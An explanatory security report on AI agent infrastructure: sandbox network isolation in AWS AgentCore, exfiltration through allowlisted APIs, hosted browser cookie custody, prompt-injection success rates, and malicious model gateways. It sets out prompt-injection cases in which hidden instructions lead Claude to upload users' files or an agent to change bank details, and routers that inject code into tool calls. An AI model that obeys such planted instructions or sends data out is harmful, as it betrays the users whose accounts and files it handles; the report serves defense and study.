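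In its public statement, AWS said its services were "operating as expected". It explained that Sandbox mode gives code access to S3, Amazon's file storage service, and that the code needs lookups to find S3. It advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode. Yet AWS gave the problem a severity score of 7.5 on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10, and sent the researcher a $100 gift card. The report's initial score was 8.1, and both scores count as "high".

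AWS had a point about S3, since customers had asked for access to it from Sandbox mode. But finding S3 requires looking up only Amazon's own names, not any name on the internet, and the April fix made that distinction. Even if AWS's engineers always intended the lookups to work, the statement is hard to reconcile with the original documentation, where customers had read that there was no external access.

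### Who was responsible for each boundary

AWS was responsible for compute isolation, and neither team reported breaking it. The closest either came was when Unit 42 found that code in the sandbox could get permission to write to a storage area belonging to AWS. AWS replied that its software used this permission to save logs, and that the permission covered only one narrow location. The researchers did not reach another customer's data.

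AWS was responsible for enforcing the network modes and documenting how each one worked, and the customer was responsible for choosing one. A customer who chose Sandbox mode in October 2025 because the documentation promised no external access had done its part.

AWS then changed the description to "limited external network access". The software stayed the same, but customers who needed complete isolation were now responsible for choosing VPC mode. New customers could take the limit into account, but those who had set up their sandboxes in the autumn had little reason to reread the page. BeyondTrust did not publish its findings until almost three months after AWS decided against a fix.

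Under AWS's shared responsibility model, customers are responsible for permissions, and they assign a role to each Code Interpreter. But AWS's starter toolkit created a role for any developer who did not supply one. According to BeyondTrust, this default role could read every file in the account's S3 storage and had full access to its DynamoDB databases and to every password and key in Secrets Manager. Other people's example projects used the same role for the Code Interpreter. AWS also let customers use a single role for the interpreter, the agent's runtime or a gateway, so a sandbox could end up with a role created for a gateway, including access to secrets the sandbox doesn't need.

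In a second article, Unit 42 reported that the toolkit's default role let an agent read the memories of every other agent in the account, run code in any of the account's interpreters and download other agents' software. Unit 42 called this problem "Agent God Mode". AWS told the researchers that such roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation.

The toolkit's documentation now shows narrower permissions. The sample policy in AWS's *Runtime Permissions* grants no access to S3 files, DynamoDB or Secrets Manager, although it still lets an agent download any software image stored in the account. AWS may have reduced the role's permissions, or the researchers may have looked at a different version of it. Either way, developers have to check the actual role in their account, since changing a template does not necessarily change the roles already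 created from it.

AWS shares responsibility with the customer for a bad default role, because AWS chose the permissions in it. People use a starter toolkit so that they do not have to write permissions themselves, and the least experienced developers are the most likely to keep the defaults. Customers should still review the role before using real data.

Amazon's promise of complete network isolation probably made the permission problem worse. Unit 42 notes that customers who trust the word "sandbox" often attach powerful roles they would never give an interpreter in Public mode. A false claim about network isolation could therefore weaken the permission boundary too, making it a common-cause failure.

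### How isolated the service is now

The lookup problem in Sandbox mode is fixed. Gebala, a cloud security practitioner, tested all three modes on 26 April 2026. In Sandbox mode, lookups of outside names failed. Lookups of Amazon's names worked, but the code could connect to only one of the four Amazon services tested, S3.

In VPC mode, the code could still look up outside domain names even though the test network had no route to the internet, because private networks on AWS use an Amazon lookup service that resolves any domain name. Gebala did not try to send data out this way, but the path appeared to be open. Adding Amazon's DNS Firewall with a list of permitted names closed it.

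AWS had said that VPC mode offers "complete control over DNS resolution", which is true, but the customer has to use that control. A customer who moved to VPC mode in March and never set up the firewall may have ended up more exposed to this leak than one who stayed in Sandbox mode until the April fix.

BeyondTrust, which was in direct contact with AWS, says AWS tightened Sandbox mode on 15 April. That is more likely to be right than Gebala's belief that the change came before Unit 42 published on 7 April, which a test on 26 April cannot establish.

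AWS now describes Sandbox mode more cautiously. AWS's *Resource management* says the mode provides "limited external network access to AWS services" and names S3. An automatic AWS compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, tests whether an interpreter is on a private network. Interpreters in Sandbox mode fail it, as do those in Public mode.

New flaws since April have made it easier to get hostile code into the sandbox or to exploit a broad role:

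- In June, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the software kit that developers use to control the Code Interpreter. The function for installing packages did not check package names properly, so a specially written name could get past its checks.
- AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) disclosed another flaw in the same function five weeks later. It let an attacker run commands in the sandbox, and affected versions before 1.18.1. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, reports that attackers could use flaws in the kit to reach a customer's AWS credentials.
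- In October, according to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), the security company Zenity used one prompt injection against one public agent to take over every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The attack relied on a default role with far too many permissions, almost eleven months after Unit 42 had reported that kind of problem to AWS.

The two flaws in the software kit also show that a hosted service can have parts the host does not update. AWS can repair its own network quickly, but each developer has to install the new version of the kit.

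Responding to the original finding in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, argues that controls around the edge of a sandbox are fundamentally insufficient for agents. This case doesn't support so strong a claim, since a filter on lookups stopped the leak in Sandbox mode and a similar one worked in Gebala's private network. But Varadarajan is right that a developer should not rely on the edge alone, because even a correctly enforced network rule may permit more than its author intended.

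### Permitted addresses that many customers share

Code in Sandbox mode could still reach S3 after AWS fixed the lookups. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* explains that the code could read and write files in other organisations' storage areas as well as the customer's own. An attacker could open an S3 account and have the code send files there.

Restricting the interpreter's role alone would not prevent this, because the code could reach some outside storage without using a role. In VPC mode, the customer can write a rule that lists the permitted storage areas. Sonrai Security does not regard the S3 access as a vulnerability, since AWS built it on purpose and documented it. AWS also cannot know which storage areas a customer needs, and restricting access now might break legitimate work.

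The same problem can affect any egress allowlist, which is a list of the addresses that a sandbox may contact. Such a list usually names hosts (computers or services on the internet), but a large online service may use one host for all its customers. A rule that permits this host controls which company receives the data, but not which of its customers does. Encryption makes the customer harder to check, because a simple filter can read the name of the host but not the account key inside the request.

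Anthropic had this problem with its own API. In 2025 it gave Claude's code sandbox limited network access, with a default setting called "Package managers only". The security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the short list of permitted addresses included Anthropic's API, which lets customers upload files. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he describes a document with hidden instructions that got Claude to save part of a user's chat history and upload it with the attacker's API key. The file went through an approved address to the attacker's account. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes.

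Rehberger reported this on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope because it considered the problem a model safety issue. By 30 October it had confirmed that such reports were in scope and blamed an error in its process. Rehberger had argued that the network setting was itself a security flaw, whatever the model did, and suggested that the sandbox should only be able to communicate with the logged-in user's account.

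The flaw then turned up in Cowork, a new Anthropic product. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of it, the security company PromptArmor used the same route to take confidential property documents from a user's folder. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* says that Anthropic had acknowledged the earlier flaw but had not fixed it. The main demonstration used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but PromptArmor also obtained files in a separate test with the stronger Opus 4.5. The user did not have to approve any step.

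Anthropic's advice at the time was to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that this was unreasonable for a product aimed at non-programmers. The advice was also poor protection against this attack, since the upload went to a service that Cowork contacts all the time.

Anthropic later fixed the problem in Cowork with a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and allows only those with the token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. Anthropic put the check there because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. The company now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting an address also permits everything code can do there.

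This is essentially the fix Rehberger had proposed, and it addresses the cause. But Anthropic describes it only for Cowork, and Rehberger found the flaw in claude.ai. The proxy also runs inside the same virtual machine as the code it restricts, so code that took complete control of that machine might get around it.

Anthropic also draws the lesson from the incident that standard isolation software such as gVisor held up while its own, newer proxy failed. AgentCore partly fits this pattern, because the problem was in the network rules around Firecracker rather than in Firecracker itself. In October 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported another failure of this kind. The security company AIR had found that code in Vercel's sandbox could get data past the network allowlist to a destination that was not on it. Checking the entries on the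 list would not have helped in that case.

Developers can test for the shared-address problem fairly easily by opening a second account on each allowlisted service and trying to send it a harmless file from inside the sandbox. If the file arrives, an attacker's account could probably receive data too. The test is worth running on package registries and code-hosting sites, where anyone can open an account, and on the two OpenAI addresses that OpenAI's self-hosted sandboxes must reach.

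## Hosted browsers and the custody of logged-in accounts

Many suppliers put their invoices behind a login, so the browser that fetches an invoice often needs a password, while the sandbox that checks the invoice's sums does not. A developer who rents that browser leaves an account logged in on another company's machines, sometimes for months. Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents, and Amazon, which offers AgentCore Browser, both document how this works, and their defaults differ.

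### How an agent drives a remote browser

The developer's harness uses an API key to request a session from Browserbase, which runs a copy of Chrome in its own virtual machine and returns a connection address. According to Browserbase's *Using a browser session*, the harness then has five minutes to connect before the session ends. The connection normally uses the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a set of commands that programmers also use to debug web pages. These commands let the harness open an address, click, type, take a screenshot and read cookies, so anyone who gets hold of the connection controls the browser.

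The model and the browser communicate only through the harness. The harness turns each page into something the model can read, such as HTML, simplified text or a screenshot, and sends it through the model API. The model replies with an action, such as clicking "Download invoice", and the harness passes that action to the browser. The contents of the page therefore reach both the browser provider and the model provider.

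Both services also have a live view, where a person can watch the session and take over the controls, for example to log in by hand. AWS's *Resource and session management* lists separate permissions for automating a browser and for opening its live view, so a developer can grant one without the other.

A Browserbase session starts with an empty profile by default, so the agent would have to log in every time. To avoid this, the developer can create a Context, a saved profile that Browserbase loads into later sessions. Browserbase's *Contexts* lists what a Context holds, which includes cookies, the databases that websites keep in the browser, saved form entries and site settings. Browserbase encrypts Contexts in storage and keeps them until the developer deletes them. AWS added browser profiles in February 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles*, 2026). These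 hold cookies and local storage, and AWS saves them only when the developer's code triggers a save.

When a session ends, Browserbase destroys the virtual machine, but a recording may remain. Browserbase logs and records every session by default and keeps the video for up to 30 days. The developer can turn off both logging and recording for any session. According to AWS's *Session Recording and Replay*, AWS records nothing until the developer enables recording, and then puts the files in the developer's own S3 storage.

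Deleting a Context is permanent, and no new session can use it. But deletion at Browserbase doesn't log the agent out of the supplier's website. Any cookies someone has already copied keep working until the website rejects them, so a developer should log out at the website before deleting the Context.

### What the provider holds or could see

| Data | Browserbase | AgentCore Browser |
|---|---|---|
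| Cookies | In the running browser, and in a Context if the developer saves one | In the running browser, and in a profile if the developer saves one |
| Passwords | In the running browser during login; possibly in logs, which cover input and network requests | In the running browser during login; possibly in recordings, which cover form entries |
| Page contents | In the running browser, and in logs by default | In the running browser, and in recordings if enabled |
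| Screenshots and video | In recordings by default | In recordings if enabled |
| Network addresses | The sites visited and the address from which the harness connects | The same |

Turning off logs limits what Browserbase stores, but its machine still has to process every page, and the live view keeps working. Browserbase retains basic session details, such as times and region, but cannot look up what happened if the developer later asks for help. Enterprise customers can keep Contexts and downloaded files in their own S3 storage, but Browserbase's machine still has to load a Context's cookies in a usable form before Chrome can send them to a website.

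Session cookies deserve at least as much protection as passwords. When someone logs in, the website gives the browser a session cookie, usually a long random string. The browser sends it back with each request, and the website treats whoever sends it as the logged-in user. A thief who copies the cookie doesn't need the password or a one-time code, because the real user has already supplied them.

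A cookie is less useful to a thief than a password in some ways. It may expire, for example after 30 days, and the website can cancel it. Some sites ask for the password again before a payment, and others reject a cookie that arrives from an unfamiliar device. But on a site that uses one-time codes, a thief could do more with a working cookie than with the password alone.

Anyone with the developer's Browserbase API key and a Context's ID can obtain that Context's cookies. Browserbase's instructions for combining two Contexts have the developer's code load each one, read its cookies and copy them into a third. The guidance for Stagehand, Browserbase's automation software, advises developers to treat the ID as a credential. On AWS, permissions control who can load a profile, and AWS's *Using browser profiles* warns customers to restrict those permissions because profiles may contain authentication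 cookies. An overly broad role, like the toolkit's default role that Unit 42 criticised, could therefore expose website accounts as well as files.

### An isolated browser with a hostile page inside

Browserbase promises each browser its own virtual machine and network segment, with no reuse. These are strong protections against a page that tries to attack another tenant or the developer's network.

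Virtual machine isolation and cookie restrictions do much less against malicious instructions in a web page's text. Suppose someone hides a line in a supplier's portal telling the agent to replace the bank details on file. The agent opens the settings page, types the new account number and clicks "Save", using a valid cookie on the website where it belongs. Nothing has escaped from the virtual machine, and the website receives an ordinary request from a logged-in user.

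Browserbase's *Your AI browser is one malicious &lt;div&gt; away from going rogue* accepts that some prompt injections will succeed and proposes containment. Containment is a good defense against malicious code, but the damage to an account happens on the website, outside the container. AWS's *Prompt injection security* makes the customer responsible for preventing injection in applications built on Bedrock, Amazon's AI platform.

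A provider can still help by restricting which sites the browser can visit. HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, describes sending AgentCore Browser's traffic through a firewall that permits only approved domains, regardless of the agent's instructions. The firewall would stop the agent from sending invoices to an attacker's website. It wouldn't protect the bank details in the supplier's portal, since the agent needs access to that portal. It also has the shared-address problem, because an attacker may have an account on an approved site.

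### How often attacks on browser agents succeed

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, attacks succeeded between 0% and 98% of the time. Much of the spread comes from how hard the attacker tries, and some from the choice of model.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with new safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, the corresponding rates, cited earlier, were 31.5% and 0.5%. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic ran those tests with professional attackers and 129 web environments it had kept out of the model's training. The higher rate without safeguards probably reflects a harder test more than a weaker model. In coding environments, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards.

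Newer models did better still. Besides Opus 5's clean result on the 129 scenarios, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack worked against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 on an older test, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic designed that test for the product's pilot, so it may now be too easy.

Developers no longer learn much from testing agents with hand-written attacks. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) copied attack techniques from earlier papers by hand and tried them on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in tasks such as online banking and email. The earlier papers had reported headline success rates of 42% to 98%, mainly against models since retired or the most vulnerable model in each study. None of the 140 copied attacks worked, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. A simple automated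 attacker with five tries per case also failed. But when Saban put hostile instructions in the skill files that coding agents load, the best attack succeeded every time against Sonnet 4.6 and in 79% of attempts against GPT-5.4. An agent that processes invoices in a browser and also writes code could therefore resist attacks in the browser but still be fooled by a malicious skill file.

The most demanding public test is *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at two universities and Perplexity, which makes a browser agent. It ran injections collected from real websites against seven models on 1,024 tasks. When an attack failed, another model revised the injection based on the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. After revision, attacks succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65.23% against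 GPT-5.5 and 78.81% to 95.41% against the other five.

A real attacker could do much of this in private by renting the same model and practising on a copy of the agent. But the attacker would have to guess the user's task, which the test supplied. The researchers also didn't run the revised attacks against the strongest models of the time, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of tasks when the goal was only to corrupt the agent's answer, and on 7.90% when the goal was to change something, such as a file or a message. Even the lower rate is far too high for an agent that handles payments.

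| Test | Attacks | Success rate | Who could have stopped the successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Automated, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0%; 1.4% with safeguards | Anthropic, whose safeguards blocked most; the developer, by requiring approval |
| VentureBeat on Opus 4.8 | Professional attackers, 129 environments | 31.5%; 0.5% with safeguards | Anthropic and the developer, in the same ways |
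| Saban, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Hand-written | 0% | None succeeded; the models resisted without help |
| Chen and colleagues, corrupted answers | Revised up to 64 times | Sonnet 5: 40.57%; GPT-5.5: 81.43% | The model provider; the developer, by checking answers against another source |
| Chen and colleagues, changed data | Revised up to 64 times | Sonnet 5: 7.90%; GPT-5.5: 28.52% | The model provider; the developer, by limiting the account; the website, by asking for confirmation |

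Isolation between tenants would have stopped none of these attacks. A browser provider could have blocked only those that needed a forbidden website.

An agent's actions are harder for a developer to check in a browser than in a dedicated payment tool. A payment tool receives a named payee and an amount, which a fixed rule can check, while a browser may receive only an instruction to click at a certain point on the screen. It is often easier to give the agent a restricted account on the website, such as one that can read invoices but not edit bank details, than to check each click.

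Using several models helps less when they fail on the same tasks, as they often did in tests by Chen and colleagues. The attacks succeeded against all seven models on 284 tasks, or 27.73%, compared with about 12% expected from multiplying the seven success rates as if failures were independent. On about nine in ten of the tasks where Sonnet 5 failed, the other six models all failed too, although the attacker wrote a separate injection for each model.

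Screening pages before the agent acts looks more promising. The models that Chen and colleagues tested as agents followed some injections, but when asked separately, they recognised 74.15% of these as attacks. A second call to the same model might therefore have caught most of them, though it would also have flagged some clean pages. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about one in seven. The researchers' own small detector wrongly flagged only 1.35% of clean HTML pages, though they had trained it on the same collection. Even at that rate, if one page in a thousand carried an injection, the developer would get about 13 false alarms for each real attack.

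### Filling a login without showing it to the model

A password manager can keep the password away from the model. In *Securing AI-driven browser workflows with Browserbase and 1Password*, 1P_Blake (2025), a community manager at the password company 1Password, announced a tool that does this for Browserbase. When an agent in Browserbase's Director product needs to log in, it sends a request to the user's device. If the user approves, the 1Password app sends the login through an encrypted channel to a 1Password extension in the remote browser, which fills in the form. 1Password notes that Browserbase may learn whether a matching login exists even if the user refuses.

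The encrypted channel ends in a browser that runs on Browserbase's machine, so the user still has to trust Browserbase while the extension fills in the password. The resulting cookie stays in that browser too.

A similar product for Claude, which MacRumors (2026) covered in July, works in the browser on the user's own Mac. 1Password says that Claude stops reading the page while 1Password's extension fills in and submits the login. If the submission fails, the extension clears the password before Claude reads the page again. The extension fills in a login only on a website saved with that login, which also protects against fake login pages. But 1Password relies on Anthropic's software to identify each agent session accurately.

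Both arrangements establish that a person approved the use of a particular login, and they keep the password out of the model's input. They do not control what the agent does next, so an injected instruction to change bank details would work just as well as it would without them. 1Password lists the agent's behaviour after login among its accepted risks and leaves it to the agent product's own safeguards.

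Approval also requires a person to be present. For unattended agents, Browserbase's *Introduction* to another 1Password integration describes code that fetches logins through a service account, which doesn't need approval each time. This keeps passwords out of the source code, but the developer's program handles them directly, and anyone who steals the service account's token can fetch every login the account is allowed to read.

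### Signed requests from agents

Websites have long tried to recognise automated visitors by their network addresses or by the name a program sends, which is easy to fake. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, uses cryptographic signatures instead. An agent's operator publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. Browserbase says it adopted the system in September 2025 in partnership with the internet company Cloudflare and the identity company Stytch.

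A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the secret key and that nobody altered the signed parts. The website can then admit known agents, limit what they do or block an operator whose agents misbehave. But if many customers share the operator's key, a block would punish all of them for what one customer's agent did.

The signature does not show that the user wanted the action, because an agent that is following an injected instruction still sends requests with valid signatures. The operator's signature also does not identify the person whose account the agent is using, so the website still relies on the session cookie for that. A typical signature covers the website's address and a short period of validity but not the contents of a form, so it would not authenticate the new bank details. A website could still use the signature to require a person's confirmation whenever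 an agent tries to change bank details.

### A hosted browser or the user's own

A hosted browser is the better choice when the agent visits unfamiliar pages or works unattended. Malicious code runs on a disposable machine, away from the user's files, and the provider keeps Chrome up to date. The developer can also log in to only one account, so the agent can't access anything else. Browserbase recommends a separate Context for each site and login, mainly to keep Contexts small, but this also limits what a hijacked session can access.

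When an agent uses a browser on the user's own machine, the cookies stay on the user's disk and no browser company has custody of them. The user can watch the agent and close the window. Websites also recognize the device and network address, so they are less likely to demand another login. The model provider still receives the pages the agent reads.

The main disadvantage is that people's everyday browsers are often logged in to email, banking and work accounts at once. One successful injection could reach any of these accounts the agent has permission to visit. Claude in Chrome runs in such a browser and can act without asking for approval each time. Anthropic uses a classifier, a model that checks each proposed action against the user's request and blocks those that don't match. Users who prefer to approve actions themselves can change the setting.

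A separate browser profile on the user's machine avoids much of this exposure. If the developer doesn't specify a profile, Stagehand starts Chrome with a temporary one and deletes it afterwards, so the agent begins without any of the user's logins. For someone who wants help with one account and can stay at the computer, a separate local profile is probably safer than an everyday browser or a profile saved with a provider. A hosted browser makes more sense for an invoice agent that runs overnight, provided its login can't change payment details.

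## Which model answers a model API, and who can alter the reply

An agent with a perfectly isolated sandbox and browser still acts on whatever its model API returns. The developer requests a model by name, and the reply usually contains text, any tool calls for the harness to carry out, a model name, and a count of tokens (the short pieces of text by which providers charge). Whoever runs the endpoint, the address that answers the request, controls all these fields, so the model name in the reply is an unverified claim by the operator.

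An operator can keep the name and change what lies behind it:

- **Version.** A newer, older or smaller model may answer some or all requests.
- **Numerical precision.** A model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Storing them with fewer digits, known as quantization, makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its behaviour.
- **System prompt.** The operator can add instructions ahead of the developer's own.
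- **Safety filters.** The operator can tighten, loosen or remove the software that screens requests and replies.

Any of these could affect how well an invoice agent resists prompt injection. A developer who tested the agent in March knows only how it behaved with the combination in use at the time.

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three other companies' models a system prompt saying they were Meta's Llama, and the models usually then claimed to be Llama. Even without such a prompt, models asked about their own size or precision answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

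### Comparing two sets of replies

A language model picks its words partly at random, so one odd reply proves little. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares many replies using a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets of replies could have come from the same source.

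Suppose the prompt is "The invoice is" and each endpoint gives three replies.

| Trusted copy | API |
|---|---|
| due on Friday | paid in full |
| due on Monday | paid on Friday |
| due on Friday | paid in full |

1. Score each pair of replies by counting the positions where the words match. "Due on Friday" and "due on Monday" score 2.
2. Average the scores within each column and between the columns. The three pairs from the trusted copy average 7/3, the three from the API average 5/3, and the nine mixed pairs average 5/9.
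3. Add the two averages within columns and subtract twice the average between them: 7/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 5/9 = 26/9, or about 2.89. If both columns came from the same model, the result would tend to be near zero.
4. Shuffle the six replies into two new groups of three and repeat the calculation. There are ten ways to divide them, and the real division gives the highest result of all.

If the two endpoints were identical, the real division would still rank first one time in ten. Testers usually want that chance below 5%, so this result isn't strong enough to show that the endpoints differ, even though the columns look quite different. Testers would need to collect more replies.

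The test by Gao and colleagues caught a typical alteration, such as quantization, 77.4% of the time, using an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, they tried it on 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models and it flagged 11. Each audit cost under $1. One Perplexity endpoint's replies differed from those of Meta's published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Gao's co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues say the company learned of the research only when it became public.

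A flag shows that the replies differ, which an honest setup mistake can also cause. The test also needs something to compare against. Anyone can download Llama, but outsiders have no trusted copy of Claude or GPT. For those models, a developer can compare a reseller with the official API, or the official API with its own earlier replies. Neither comparison shows whether the official API served the advertised model.

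### What the tests miss

An operator can try to avoid detection by using a substitute model for only some replies. Cai and colleagues found that when only 20% of replies came from a quantized model, the two-sample test did no better than chance. An operator could also recognise well-known test questions and send just those to the real model. Log probabilities, the model's own scores for the words it chose, give a stronger signal, but the operator has to provide them and the tester needs a reference copy of the model. In March 2025, OpenAI provided them for the top 20 candidates at each step, while Anthropic provided none.

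A model can also pass an identity test and still perform badly. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that don't document where their replies come from. It found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three of them closely. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares replies to fixed questions with profiles of known models. At two of the three services, the supposed GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

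The endpoints selling Gemini 2.5 Flash all passed the fingerprint test, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% for Google's own API. A changed setting or an added prompt could explain the gap, or the fingerprint result could be wrong. In a trial of endpoints whose real models were known, the fingerprint test missed 5% of substitutions, and the two-sample test missed 18.67%.

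Safety results also differed. Against one jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the three resellers' versions scored about 0.67. For GPT-5 mini under another jailbreak, one reseller's score was twice the official one, although both were very low. A developer should therefore run safety tests through the endpoint the agent will actually use.

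In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements, from tests of 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked each reseller questions that the official models usually answer correctly and cheaper models often miss. To see how much substitution these questions would reveal, they mixed official answers with those of three cheaper models. The table gives the results for two of the cheaper models.

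| Share of Astra's answers replaced | Detected when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Astra | Detected when GPT-6 Luna replaced Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 77.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

So a reseller could send a quarter of its Astra traffic to Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, and this test would almost never catch it. These rates are also optimistic, since the researchers chose the questions partly because these cheaper models got them wrong.

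Among the real services, seven of the ten cheap resellers gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers retested 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of reseller and model had changed status. One reseller that charged the official price did well in the first test. In the second, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly, so part of its traffic may have been going to an older model.

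For a question that the official API counted as 36 tokens, three resellers reported more than 4,400. Either a long hidden system prompt or false accounting would explain the difference. At the one reseller where Wu and colleagues could check the account balance, the customer paid for the extra tokens.

Newer methods address some of these gaps. Honest providers also change settings, such as how randomly a model picks words, and a simple comparison may wrongly flag this as substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, separates the two by how the replies change. A changed setting tends to shift a whole batch of replies, whereas occasional substitution adds a few that are unusual for the claimed model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests 16 models and estimates what share of traffic goes to a substitute. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026)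 checks only whether the model behind an API has changed since an earlier date. That may be the most useful check for a developer who has already tested an agent, because any change is a reason to test again.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Quality can fall without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes separate faults that made Claude's replies worse between August and early September of that year:

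- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).
- A misconfiguration put odd characters or broken code into some replies.
- A bug in software for Google's chips sometimes made the system choose worse words than it should have.

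The longest of these problems degraded customers' replies from 5 August to 4 September, according to status notes quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bug on Google's chips was especially hard to find because it came and went with unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

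An outside test might not have done better. Even at its peak, the routing error affected a smaller share of requests than the 20% substitution that the two-sample test failed to detect. A customer who ran 25 prompts on a quiet day in early August would probably have noticed nothing.

Anthropic says it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Nothing in the postmortem contradicts this, but customers cannot confirm it from the replies they get, because a deliberate downgrade and a routing error can look the same.

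The fault may also lie outside the model. In April 2026, Anthropic traced two months of complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to the agent's harness. Willison (2026) highlights one change that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after an hour of idle time. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every turn after that, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Even a perfect test of the model API would have missed this bug, because it was in the harness.

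### Why a gateway can rewrite a tool call

Encryption protects a request only while it travels between two computers. When a developer enters a gateway's address in place of the model provider's, the harness's encrypted connection ends at the gateway. The gateway decrypts the request, chooses a provider and opens a second encrypted connection to it. The reply comes back the same way, so the gateway holds both the request and the reply as readable text, including prompts, files and any passwords in them.

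A gateway that can read the reply can also change it. If the model's reply contains a call to pay account A, the gateway can substitute account B before passing the call on. The altered call is in the right format and arrives over a properly encrypted connection, so the harness has no sign of the change. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this access to readable text as the single weakness behind all the attacks a malicious gateway can carry out.

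A request may also pass through several gateways, because resellers buy from other resellers. The developer chooses only the first gateway and usually can't see the rest, as Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often gateways abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid gateways, which they call routers, from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers opened an account with each router, sent a coding agent's traffic through it, ran every returned tool call in a sandbox, and watched for suspicious activity. They also let the routers see planted credentials so they could detect any later use.

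| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only after a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took money with a planted cryptocurrency key | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers injected malicious code. That figure is probably a poor guide to established gateway companies, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the researchers left out enterprise services. For the market they studied, 2% is a minimum, because other routers may have had triggers that the researchers never set off. One router attacked only after its first 50 requests, and another only when the agent was running commands without human approval on projects written in Rust or Go.

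Wu and colleagues found no injected content in 3,332 replies from their 20 resellers. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues sent harmless standalone requests, with no credentials to steal and no commands that anyone would run. But four of their resellers returned a total of 30 tool calls after the request had forbidden them. One reseller returned 24 of these, and none recurred in the second round. The cause may have been poor software rather than malice, but either way, a harness that ran such calls automatically would have exceeded its permissions.

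Honest gateways can also expose their customers. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up badly secured gateways as decoys, which other people's services began to use. These decoys carried 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was running commands without asking anyone. A malicious operator in the researchers' place could have changed those commands.

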